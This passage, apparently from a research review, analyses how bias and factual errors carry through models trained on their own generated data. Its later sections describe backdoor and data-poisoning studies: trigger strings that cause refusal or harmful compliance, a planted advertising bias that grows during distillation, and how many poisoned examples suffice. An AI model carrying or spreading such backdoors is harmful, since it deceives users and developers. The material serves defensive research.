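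However, the results for a single round are noisy. According to the paper's main description, the restart and continual designs are identical in round one, because both take the model trained on human biographies and train it on its own output. Yet with human openings, they produced quite different models. More than half of the rise in the squared total came from attorneys in the continual run, but from fashion models in the restart run. The gap for fashion models was −19 points in one run and +46 in the other. The paper gives one value per round without a measure of spread, so a difference of two or three points between rounds or designs is weak evidence.

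The later restart rounds support the claim better. With human openings, the gap stayed above its starting value in every round, while the MMLU score fell only three points over five rounds. With whole biographies, the model in round four recognised professions correctly 83 percent of the time, up from 80 percent at the start, but its gap had grown to 19.7. So bias can grow in a model that still works well, though the experiment does not establish which change comes first.

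After four further rounds on human biographies, the control run's MMLU score was 34.6, close to the 33.8 after four continual rounds with human openings. Most of the decline in MMLU therefore came from repeated training on one narrow kind of text, whether people or a model wrote it. The gap, however, was larger with generated text, ending at 20.4 compared with 12.6 in the control. Proskurina and colleagues do not report SOFA scores for the control, so repeated training alone might explain part of the doubling.

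### Political news written by GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already raised the question of whether bias and collapse are separate problems. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Given each article's headline and successive blocks of its text, the model wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. The researchers joined these continuations into a new article and trained the next generation on the new articles, continuing for ten generations. A classifier trained on human-written news sorted the results by political leaning.

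Before this training began, 47 percent of the articles GPT-2 wrote were right-leaning and 48 percent were centrist, which leaves about 5 percent for the left. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54 percent, and repeated training on the model's own output raised it to a peak of 68 percent in the sixth generation. One seed article, from a left-leaning outlet, discussed the electoral dilemma behind Donald Trump's immigration policy. The first generated version replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants", and by the fourth generation the text mostly praised Trump's character.

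The seed data contained equal numbers from each side, so the growth came from the model or from the way it generated text. The experimenters used deterministic generation, which normally means taking the most likely next token every time. As Taori and Hashimoto showed, a model that always gives its most likely answer exaggerates whatever is already common. Random sampling might have produced less growth.

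By the tenth generation, much of the text was also incoherent, although perplexity had improved here too. To separate this collapse from the growth in bias, Wang, Wu and colleagues kept 10 percent of the real articles in every round. This prevented the collapse and left 42 percent of the generated articles right-leaning at the end, a smaller share than GPT-2 had produced before any training. Accumulating all earlier data worked about as well. They therefore reported in the first version of the paper that both measures reduce bias growth as well as collapse.

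Later versions of the paper conclude that bias can grow even when text quality doesn't decline, based partly on an experiment with a different seed, in which all 1,518 articles came from centrist outlets. When 10 percent of the articles in every round were real, the text stayed coherent, but its centrist share rose from 73 to 88 percent.

This is amplification only relative to the first trained model. Every article in the seed data came from a centrist outlet, so the model was moving closer to its seed data, not beyond them. The balanced experiment fits this explanation, because the real articles pulled the output back towards an even split. In both experiments, keeping human data made the model more like that data, which helps only if the data are sound.

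Wang, Wu and colleagues also looked for separate causes of changes in bias and text quality inside GPT-2. They compared the weights of 9,216 neurons across 66 trained versions of the model. Changes in 3,243 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 363 expected by chance, so the overlap is not evidence of a common mechanism. These correlations do not show that the neurons cause the bias.

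A second comparison used activations instead of weights and linked 3,062 neurons to bias but only two to quality. The authors treat this contrast as particularly strong evidence. However, if the neurons varied independently, about 460 of the 9,216 would pass the test by chance, so a count of two is hard to interpret.

In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues add a more direct argument, using statistical simulations to show that bias can grow without any sampling error, the random loss of rare examples that drives model collapse. This agrees with the theory that learners that always pick the most likely hypothesis can exaggerate a leaning no matter how many examples they receive.

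### Tweets by US senators

GPT-2 drifted to the right, but Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found a tendency to drift left. They sorted tweets that US senators wrote in 2021 into a left-wing and a right-wing half, then made five seed sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tweets came from the left-wing half.

Each chain ran for 20 generations. In each generation, a fresh model, chosen at random from four small open models, trained on tweets drawn from a growing pool and then added its own tweets to the pool. This is a restart design with accumulation. In most experiments, new human posts also entered the pool every round. A larger model scored the tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral.

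The result depended on the seed. Strong bias on either side shrank, a moderate left-wing bias grew, and a moderate right-wing bias turned into a left-wing one. These look like three different effects, but one process can produce all of them. Suppose that every chain drifts towards a score of 44, slightly left of neutral, and covers half the distance over the experiment. With these invented figures, the outcomes are:

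| Seed data | After the loop | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (far left) | 27 | shrinks from 40 points to 23 |
| 48 (slightly left) | 46 | grows from 2 points to 4 |
| 54 (slightly right) | 49 | reverses |
| 90 (far right) | 67 | shrinks from 40 points to 17 |

Kovač and colleagues suggest that the drift combines a shift towards neutral tweets with a shift to the left. Extreme tweets on both sides became rarer, neutral ones became more common, and mildly partisan ones stayed about as frequent. The shift to the left was clearer when the experimenters excluded the neutral tweets. The tweets were still about politics, so the drift was not just a change of topic.

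Whether drift counts as amplification depends on where the judge puts the neutral point. If the judge scored every tweet five points too far left, the direction of the drift would be the same, but a neutral seed would count as slightly left-wing, and a move to the left would look like amplification of an existing bias. The finding that strong bias shrank is therefore more reliable than the labels on the moderate cases.

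A bias may also stay within the kind of text that contains it. In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then tested whether properties of the human text, such as its quality and variety, predicted how much the generated text deteriorated. Only three of the 21 significant relationships they found linked one kind of text to another. The test did not include political leaning, but the result suggests that a flaw in the tweets might have little effect on generated encyclopaedia articles.

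### Groups that disappear from the data

Training models on generated data can also change how often a group appears. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators, each on the previous one's pictures, and used classifiers to label the results. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group shrank until it disappeared from the generated pictures. On FairFace, a set chosen for its balance of race and gender, the pictures deteriorated badly but the groups kept their shares.

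It is hard to predict which group will take over. In a version of the experiment with coloured digits, the generator ended up drawing shapes that looked like an 8, or like all the digits on top of one another. The experimenters had divided the digits into two classes, those below 5 and those 5 or above, so the higher class took over because blurred digits happen to look like an 8. The two colours, which stood for social groups, remained about equally common. On photographs of house numbers, a similar generator drifted towards the digit 3, so the lower class took over, and one colour also came to dominate.

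Wyllie and colleagues used the label "beneficial" for whichever class came to dominate, as if it stood for a favourable decision. This makes the consequences for the two groups easy to follow, but the beneficial class dominates by definition, so its dominance is not a finding.

They also ran chains of classifiers, each trained on the labels of the one before. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digit and house-number pictures fell by 10 to 15 percent, and on the house numbers the treatment of the two groups became clearly more unequal. But when they compared each classifier with its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, accuracy was nearly 100 percent and the inequality nearly zero. A developer who checks each generation only against data from the previous one will miss a slow drift, because that data drifts too.

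*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, by Wang, Cai and colleagues, studies loops in which a model receives fewer queries from groups it serves badly. Suppose a chatbot handles a dialect poorly, and a tenth of the remaining users who speak it give up in each round. After ten rounds, only 35 percent of those users are left. Fresh data normally dilute a bias, but here they contain correspondingly few examples of the dialect.

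### Bias inherited from generated examples

Developers often use generated examples to fill gaps in human data, for instance by adding records about a group with few entries. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, point out that the reported benefits of this practice often assume that the examples in the prompt are unbiased. If a hospital has records of only ten patients from a minority and eight of them happen to be smokers, a model asked for 1,000 similar records may make most of the new patients smokers. The data would then include more patients from the minority but overstate how common smoking is among them.

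Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, use the term *bias inheritance* for the transfer of bias from model-generated data to models trained on it. They tracked gender and cultural bias over one to five rounds, in tasks where models classified or generated text. Inherited bias does not necessarily grow, since a model trained on generated data may end up no more biased than the model that generated the data.

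### Bias in the model and bias in the seed

To find out where a bias came from, an experimenter has to measure it before any training, after training on the seed data and again after the loop. Proskurina and colleagues took all three measurements for every profession. The table shows the gap in points for five professions in the runs with human openings. A positive gap means the model recognised men more often than women.

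| Profession (other option) | Original model | After human biographies | After five continual rounds | After five restart rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney (paralegal) | 0 | +21 | +49 | +12 |
| Nurse (physician) | −4 | −9 | −43 | −12 |
| Pastor (teacher) | +30 | +44 | +42 | +47 |
| Professor (teacher) | +23 | +22 | +31 | +49 |
| Filmmaker (photographer) | +2 | −3 | −29 | −1 |

The gaps arose at different stages for different professions. The gap for professors was already in the original model, and training on the human biographies left it unchanged. The gap for attorneys appeared only after that training, and the continual loop then more than doubled it. Since the only other option was "paralegal", the model was increasingly misclassifying female attorneys as paralegals. For filmmakers, most of the gap arose during the loop. The gap for pastors was already large in the original model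 and grew by 14 points with the human biographies, but the loop hardly changed it.

Even this comparison cannot show that the proportions of men and women in the seed data caused the growth. That would have required running the same loop on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If the gap had still grown just as much, the cause would lie in the model or the training, but if it had stayed flat, balancing the seed data would be an effective remedy.

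Kovač and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they varied the seed data while keeping the same set of models. They also ran chains that used only one of the four models throughout. Changing the seed data made a large difference, while the four models gave similar results, though Falcon3-1B leaned somewhat more to the left than the others and Llama-3.2-1B somewhat less. Strongly partisan seeds still had an influence after 20 generations, although the models' own tendencies had weakened that influence. This should happen when data accumulates across generations, because the partisan human tweets stay in the pool.

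The GPT-2 experiment shows the opposite case, where a balanced seed did not protect against the model's own leaning. A developer who checked only the seed articles would have missed the problem.

### Why the results differ

The direction of political drift depends on the model. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular language models' answers with the positions of German parties, using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire for voters. The models sided more with left-leaning parties, especially the larger models. The language of the questions also changed the results. GPT-2's drift to the right is therefore a poor guide to what a newer model would do in the same loop. A model could also lean one way when answering a questionnaire and another when continuing a news story.

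Restarts limited the growth of some biases but not others. In the runs with human openings, the SOFA score reached 1.02 under continual training but only 0.66 with restarts. The equal-opportunity gap showed no clear difference, peaking at 20.4 under continual training and 19.7 with restarts. With restarts, the gap mostly jumped in the first round or two and then levelled off, which would fit a bias that enters afresh in each round and reaches a limit. The SOFA scores under continual training, by contrast, rose in every round.

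Model size may also matter, but these experiments barely test it. Proskurina and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters, GPT-2 is small by current standards, and the four models in the senator experiment have between one and two billion. If larger models have stronger political leanings, their outputs might drift further towards those leanings over repeated rounds. But larger models might also copy the seed data more faithfully, which would slow the drift. Separating these effects would require running the same loop with the same seed data on models of several sizes from one family, and repeating each run often enough to measure the random variation between runs.

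## Experiments on factual and reasoning errors in self-generated data

Factual and reasoning errors, such as a false date or a wrong sum, are easier to study than political bias because researchers can check them against a right answer. To measure political bias, they first have to decide where neutral lies. Researchers can count factual and reasoning errors in generated data, or add a known number of them and see what the next model learns.

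### How many errors generated data contain

Wang and colleagues sampled 200 of the instructions that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct, with one example for each. One author then judged each instruction and every part of its example.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
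| Are all parts valid? | 54% |

The answers were the weakest part, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce them. One person judged the examples, and with a sample of 200, the 54 percent figure could be off by about seven points either way. Many of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, which Wang and colleagues think is why they remained useful for training.

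A later dataset, Alpaca, contains 52,000 examples that a stronger OpenAI model wrote by a similar method. In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 language experts review 6,000 of them. The experts set aside 1,088 as unsuitable, often because something essential was missing, and revised 2,301 of the rest, or 47 percent. That is close to the share of faulty examples in the Self-Instruct audit, but these experts also rewrote correct answers that were too brief or too stiff. The main change corrected a miscalculation, a factual mistake or a lapse of common sense in only 6.7 percent of the revised answers, which is about 150 examples, or 3 percent of those reviewed in full. The true share of wrong answers is probably higher, because each revision counts only under its main type, and another quarter of the revisions were rewrites for fluency, relevance or logic.

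Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, sorted 146 faulty examples from Alpaca and a partly corrected version of it by type of error. Only 14 had factual or arithmetic errors, such as an answer that gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 instead of 12.33. More than half contained noise, such as leftover placeholder text. Another 13 lacked information that the task required. One of these asks for a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand but doesn't include the article, and the answer contains a made-up story about 63 rescued bears.

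The example with the invented bears may do more harm than the one with the wrong average. A model learns very little from one division error, but every example that answers without the necessary information reinforces the same habit of making things up.

### Why scattered errors do less harm

Suppose that 100 training examples all ask for the average of 10, 12 and 15. The table compares two invented sets of answers.

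| Answers in the training data | Model that always gives its likeliest answer | Model that draws answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 right, 80 wrong, each in a different way | always right | right 20% of the time |
| 40 right, 60 wrong in the same way | always wrong | right 40% of the time |

The first set has half as many right answers, but it trains the better model if models always give their most likely answer, because each of its wrong answers occurs only once. If the two models then wrote the training data for another round, errors would disappear from the first model's data and take over the second's. Scattered errors therefore cancel out only if something in the process favours the most common answer, which random sampling does not.

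Training can have this effect too. A model can learn the single rule behind correct answers to many different sums and apply it to new ones, but random mistakes follow no rule it could learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models trained on mathematics with random errors preferred the correct solution in 74.5 percent of test pairs. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the figure was 47.2 percent, about what guessing would give. Both kinds of error corrupted the same number of steps. However, random errors also come in more versions, so each version is rarer, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this rarity from the effect of having no rule.

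Weber-Genzel and colleagues found a similar contrast in instruction data. They trained a model with three billion parameters on 117 tasks, with errors in about 8 percent of the examples, and trained another on corrected versions. On other tasks, the first model scored 35.7 and the second 35.9. The first model also correctly answered some questions that had wrong answers in its training data. But another model, T0, had trained on data in which one prompt template always came with an empty answer, and when they used that template, T0 always gave an empty answer.

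The test left out every task in the training data, so the small difference in scores shows that the errors did not spread to other tasks. The test did not measure whether they hurt performance on the tasks where they appeared.

### Adding wrong answers to an arithmetic loop

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) added known errors to a loop in which a model learns from its own answers. The task was addition with the digits in reverse order, which let the model start with the ones and carry as it went. A small model with 14 million parameters first trained on two million correct sums. In each round, it solved 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained further on its answers and all the earlier data. This is continual training with accumulation, so the correct seed data stayed in the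 mixture.

The loop can work well without any filter. A model that began with sums of up to 16 digits eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. On harder tasks, such as addition in the usual digit order, unfiltered loops collapsed. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". Training on wrong answers to sums of one length makes the model worse at the next length, where it makes even more errors. But the problems also get harder every round, so some of the decline might occur even if the model copied none of its mistakes.

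To find out how many errors set off an avalanche, the experimenters first examined the mistakes the model made by itself. Most wrong digits were off by one, and missing digits clustered near the end of the answer. They then corrupted varying shares of the training answers at the end of round 5 or round 20, using four kinds of error:

- a random number of the same length as the right answer
- changes of one, up or down, in the last three digits
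- one to three digits missing from the last three places
- changed digits and missing digits together

After five more rounds, the model's accuracy on the next length of sum held up to a certain amount of error, then fell sharply. This threshold was higher for errors in round 20 than in round 5, and higher for random numbers than for errors that resembled the model's own. The later model may have been more robust because it had trained on the same rule at many more lengths. In other runs, each round also extended how far beyond its training lengths the model could add correctly.

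In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced some of the answers to the newest sums, which had 19 digits, with random numbers after eight rounds. The model still performed well when 80 percent of these answers were wrong. The newest batch normally supplies half of the training examples, so about 40 percent of all the training answers would have been wrong. Performance was worse when the errors came from a model rather than random numbers, even though the data were equally accurate. The model's own mistakes resemble one another, so they can bias the next model in a consistent direction.

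Lee and colleagues also retested the model in later rounds on 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly. Its accuracy on these sums kept falling, presumably because the accumulated data put the same wrong answers back into every training set. A model could still solve longer sums after memorising such mistakes, as if the wrong answers were exceptions to the rule.

Lee and colleagues took models that solved fewer than 98 percent of 11-digit sums and trained them on between 10,000 and a million of their own answers. The larger sets made the models worse, even though every model saw the same total number of 11-digit examples because the smaller sets were repeated more often. Perhaps a model can memorise a few mistakes individually but learns a rule from thousands of different examples of the same kind of mistake. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with hidden preferences, which many different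 number lists passed on better than a few repeated ones.

### Where sums differ from facts

The tolerance of 80 percent is unlikely to carry over to language models in general. An addition problem has one right answer, and a short rule produces it. The loop also started from two million correct sums, while Self-Instruct started from 175 tasks. The experimenters added the errors in later rounds, not in the seed data.

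A model that has learned to add can still add correctly despite a wrong sum in its training data, but no rule gives the height of Mount Everest. If the training data contain a false figure for the height, the model can correct it only from what it learned from other texts.

### False claims inside correct answers

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied what happens to false claims that a model produces while it trains. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 3,609 questions about either a collection of stories and articles or general trivia. Each model wrote out its reasoning before its final answer. The reward depended on the final answer and, for the stories,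 its format, but not on whether the reasoning was true.

A model might correctly name Mount Everest after writing that the mountain is in Arizona. Rewarding the correct answer then makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about Arizona. Depending on the model and dataset, 27 to 55 percent of the sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers contained a false claim.

GPT-4.1-mini picked out false claims by comparing the reasoning with the original story or with web pages. It turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal then measured how often each model chose the false claim before and after the training step that rewarded it. The table shows averages across the six models.

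| Questions | Before | After | Change | Change for claims that received no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | 73.5% | 79.2% | +5.7 points | +0.5 points |
| Trivia | 40.4% | 44.4% | +4.0 points | −0.1 points |

The overall increase is 4.83 percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, the false claims became about 8 percent more likely to be chosen for the stories and 10 percent more likely for trivia. The comparison in the last column uses claims from questions outside the training set.

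Selection seems to cause the increase. Training makes answers with a wrong final result less likely, and when a false claim came from such an answer, the model usually became less likely to choose that claim. The same kind of mistake therefore became more or less likely depending on whether the answer containing it reached the correct result.

In the trivia runs, the models learned claims they had retracted in their reasoning about as strongly as claims they had not retracted, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. Training raises the probability of every word in a passage, including the words of a mistake that the passage later corrects.

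The effect was strongest for hard questions, perhaps because of how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a single right answer in a group of eight gets a weight of 2.6, while seven right answers get only 0.4 each. A false claim in a right answer is therefore reinforced much more strongly when right answers are rare.

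The models also became less likely to reject the claims. When "None of the above" was an option, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. The false beliefs generally lasted through a second pass over the training questions. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the effect by only half a point.

Meanwhile, the models' accuracy on new questions rose over two passes by an average of 8.9 points for the stories and 3.2 for trivia. As in the addition loop, a developer who tracked only accuracy would see improvement while particular false claims took hold.

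A model that chooses a claim from a list might not state it without the list, so Atmakuru and Goyal also measured the probability that a model would write the claim when given only the original question. This probability also rose sharply after the reward. In a sample of 39 trivia items whose options included the true answer, the model chose the true answer less often (15 times, down from 27) and the false claim more often (14 times, up from 8). The study followed each model through one training run, so it does not show whether a new model trained on the same texts would pick up the claims.

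*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a similar weakness in mathematical reasoning, where faulty steps compound when a model trains on its own solutions round after round. A solution can reach the right result by luck, and a filter that checks only results will keep it. Letting the model choose its own training data may be worse. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models tend to prefer outputs that match their false beliefs.

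### Training on its own answers made one model more accurate

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) found in *Winning Big with Small Models* that training a model on its own answers can also reduce hallucination. They wanted a system to answer customers' questions about a Samsung television using passages from its manual. Llama-3-8B wrote questions and answers based on 208 sections of the manual, GPT-4o corrected them, and Llama-3-8B then trained on the corrected versions for one round.

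The table compares this with other versions. The factual score is the average share of an answer's claims that the manual supports. In a separate test of 100 answers, three linguistics students looked for information that was not in the manual.

| Training data | Factual score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.908 | 13 |
| Own answers to people's questions, uncorrected | 0.880 | not tested |
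| Own answers to people's questions, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.897 | 13 |
| Own questions and answers, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.921 | 7 |
| The same, with examples of saying "I don't know" | 0.946 | 6 |

The fall from 13 to 7 is small enough to be due to chance. The last version's result is more convincing, because its share of good answers rose from 75 to 91 percent, which is statistically significant.

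Correction by GPT-4o was not enough on its own, as training on its corrected answers to people's questions did not reduce hallucinations at all. A weaker corrector, Llama-3-70B, lowered the factual score to 0.820. The successful data differed in that the model had written each question from a particular passage, which would normally contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues think people's questions brought in more variety and noise. They did not test the model's own questions without correction, so GPT-4o's separate contribution remains unclear.

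Giving the model a passage also changes what it learns. Atmakuru and Goyal's models had to recall facts from memory, and training strengthened whatever they recalled in reaching a right answer. The television model was given the relevant text both during training and afterwards, so it could learn to stay close to that text. The added "I don't know" examples paired questions with the wrong passage, which taught the model to say "I don't know" when the text did not help, rather than invent details as in Alpaca's animal rescue example.

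### Which errors wash out and which lock in

An error is most likely to disappear when it is one of many different mistakes and the model can get the right answer another way, such as from a rule or a passage of text. The wrong average in Alpaca is one such error. Errors persist when the same mistake keeps recurring, whether because many examples share it, accumulated data repeat it, or a reward favours the answer that contains it. A developer therefore learns little from an overall error rate and needs to know how often the errors repeat the same mistake.

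The evidence on whether seed flaws grow is still indirect. Lee and colleagues added errors partway through a loop that taught addition, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained for a single round, and Atmakuru and Goyal followed errors the models made themselves. None of them inserted a factual error into a language model's seed data and tracked it over several rounds.

The *Dr. No* answer has features of both kinds of error. It appears repeatedly in the prompts, and confusing nationalities with countries is an easy pattern to copy. But GPT-3 was also trained on a great deal of text in which "English" is not a country, and that training would make it less likely to repeat the mistake each time it answers a new question about countries.

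## Whether planted triggers and biases reach the next model

Mistakes like the *Dr. No* answer get into seed data by accident, but someone who plants a flaw on purpose can choose which prompts trigger it and keep it rare enough to escape notice. Poisoning experiments test how few examples it takes to plant a flaw in a model, and whether the flaw then gets into the data that the model generates for its successor.

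### How few examples can plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a certain string but behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough for every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Because the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

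Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This departs from the copying and dilution formula, in which a flaw weakens as its share of the data falls. The formula fits flaws that clean examples contradict. If a few examples list "English" as a country, correct lists elsewhere teach the model not to. But clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond differently when the trigger appears.

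The Self-Instruct seed set has 175 tasks, fewer than the 250 documents in these experiments. Fine-tuning may need fewer poisoned examples than training from scratch, but a trigger in such a small set might still have to spread to more examples during generation before it could affect the next model.

### Why rare triggers seldom get into generated data

A teacher model can have a strong planted behaviour that almost never appears in the data it generates. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a setting with two developers. The first trains a model on poisoned data. The second collects queries, for instance from public datasets, has that model answer them and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker can poison the first developer's data but cannot influence the queries.

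Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2 percent poisoned. Some attacks used a trigger, while others tied a falsehood or a bias to a topic, such as a wrong value for the mathematical constant *e* or steady praise for Donald Trump. The table shows four cases where the attack on the teacher succeeded.

| Planted behaviour | Teacher's rate when tested for it | Infection rate of the generated data |
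|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for *e* | 100% | 0.22% |
| Refusal after a trigger | 100% | 0.02% |
| Negative answers after a trigger | 99.5% | 0.15% |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 85.9% | 0.05% |

Liang and colleagues describe the infection rate under ordinary poisoning as below 0.1 percent, although individual tests ranged from 0 to 1.1 percent. To explain why it was so low, they examined 4.3 million queries from three public datasets. In four pairings of a poisoned topic with a dataset, only 0.24, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.00 percent of the queries were related to the topic.

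Suppose a developer has a poisoned teacher answer 100,000 queries. At the highest of these shares, 0.24 percent, 240 queries touch on the poisoned topic, so at most 240 answers can be poisoned. At 0.09 percent, the limit is 90. Poisoning the teacher more heavily does not raise the limit, because a teacher trained on 40 percent poisoned data would still receive the same number of relevant queries. If the trigger is an odd string that nobody types, the number of poisoned answers is close to zero.

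Liang and colleagues also found that content designed to appear under unrelated queries did spread. In many tests, it appeared in more than half of the generated examples.

They conclude from the low infection rates that ordinary poisoning is unlikely to affect a model trained on the generated data. This conclusion is convincing when the poison targets a rare string, but less so when it targets a topic. The 240 slanted answers could be nearly all the examples about that politician in the dataset, and a million queries would yield 2,400 slanted answers. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found, the next model might well learn the slant.

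The result also depends on the attacker having no influence over the queries. In Self-Instruct, the seed tasks help produce the queries, so someone who poisons the seeds has some influence over them.

### A bias that ordinary requests bring out

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They planted a bias that needed no trigger, and it appeared more often in the student than in the teacher.

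In the main experiment, the researchers planted a bias toward recommending products from Gibble, a company they had made up. For example, a poisoned summary of a customer's complaint about thin glass would end by suggesting a better product from Gibble. They fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from 10 other tasks, and they trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, on the answers.

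In one version, they added 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25 percent of the teacher's data, all from the single task of summarising product reviews. In the other, they added 50 poisoned examples from the range of tasks the student would later learn. The table gives the share of answers that advertised Gibble, including results for a second pair of models. Without poisoning, the Gemma teacher and student never mentioned the company.

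| Models | Poisoned examples | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 25, one task | that task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 25, one task | other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 50, many tasks | tasks the student learned | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 50, many tasks | tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2-14B to Gemma2-2B | 50, many tasks | tasks the student learned | 63.2% | 69.4% |
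| Qwen2-14B to Gemma2-2B | 50, many tasks | tasks new to both models | 1.6% | 46.8% |

Chaudhari and colleagues report that, on new tasks, the bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher. The largest ratio comes from the last row, where the teacher hardly ever advertised on new tasks. The student advertised in about a third of its answers with one teacher and nearly half with the other, so the two results differ less than the ratios do.

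The rise from 69.4 to 76.9 percent is much less certain. Both figures are averages over three runs, with spreads of 9.8 and 7.2 points, so the ranges overlap. But the rate also rose in three other pairs of models and for five other biases. One of these biases was setting children's poems in the United States without being asked to, which rose from 76 percent in the teacher to 89 percent in the student. Some of these comparisons share a teacher or a setup, but the consistent direction makes a modest amplification likely.

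The bias may have spread to new tasks because advertisements were much more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's. The teacher saw 50 advertisements among about 10,000 examples. If it advertised as often in the distillation data as in the tests, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement, across all the tasks in the data. In the one-task version, only about 347 of the 5,000 examples would have contained one, all in review summaries, and the bias stayed within that task.

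The teacher's clean examples also came from other tasks than the student's, so there were few or no clean examples of the same task to counteract the 25 poisoned summaries. If the seed set had included hundreds of clean review summaries, more than 25 poisoned ones would probably have been needed, because this bias has no trigger and every clean summary would have counteracted it.

### Prompts determine what the teacher passes on

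The two papers agree once the prompts come into the calculation. The share of generated examples with a planted flaw is roughly

*q* × *r*

where *q* is the share of prompts that call for the flaw and *r* is how often the teacher shows it on those prompts.

| Planted flaw | Prompts that call for it (*q*) | Teacher's rate on them (*r*) | Share of generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after a rare string | almost none | 100% | almost none |
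| Slant on one topic | 0.24% | at most 100% | at most 0.24% |
| Advertising in one task of ten | 10% | 69.4% | about 7% |
| Advertising in all ten tasks | 100% | 69.2% | about 69% |

The teachers in both papers were thoroughly poisoned, so *r* was high in both. The results differ because Chaudhari and colleagues planted their bias on the kinds of request that the student's developer later used, whereas the queries that Liang and colleagues examined rarely called for the planted content.

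A developer who chooses the prompts therefore has some control over which flaws get through. But the same calculation limits what a developer can learn by inspecting the data. A dataset with no planted content may come from a clean teacher or from a badly poisoned one that was never prompted to produce it.

### What a student inherits and what it learns from the data

If some of the prompts do contain the trigger, a backdoor can appear in the student. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a student has inherited the teacher's backdoor or learned its own. Their trigger was the string "tq", and the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal sentence.

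They trained teachers from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with three random seeds for each setting. The trigger appeared at a random place in the request for half of the teachers and always at the end for the other half. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, to train a smaller student from the same family. The students learned from the teacher's answers and from the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.

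A model that refuses after "tq" might also refuse after any other odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore tested six other two-letter strings and defined *selectivity* as

*S* = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

Qwen teachers trained with a randomly placed trigger refused 96 percent of requests with "tq" and 51 percent of those with another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16 percent with "tq" and 19 percent with another string, a selectivity of −0.03, so they responded to "tq" no more than to any other odd string. Someone who tested only the trigger might mistake the 16 percent for a weak backdoor that had survived.

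The table shows the average results for all three families. The last column is for students that had no teacher.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger / other strings | Student refuses: trigger / other strings | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
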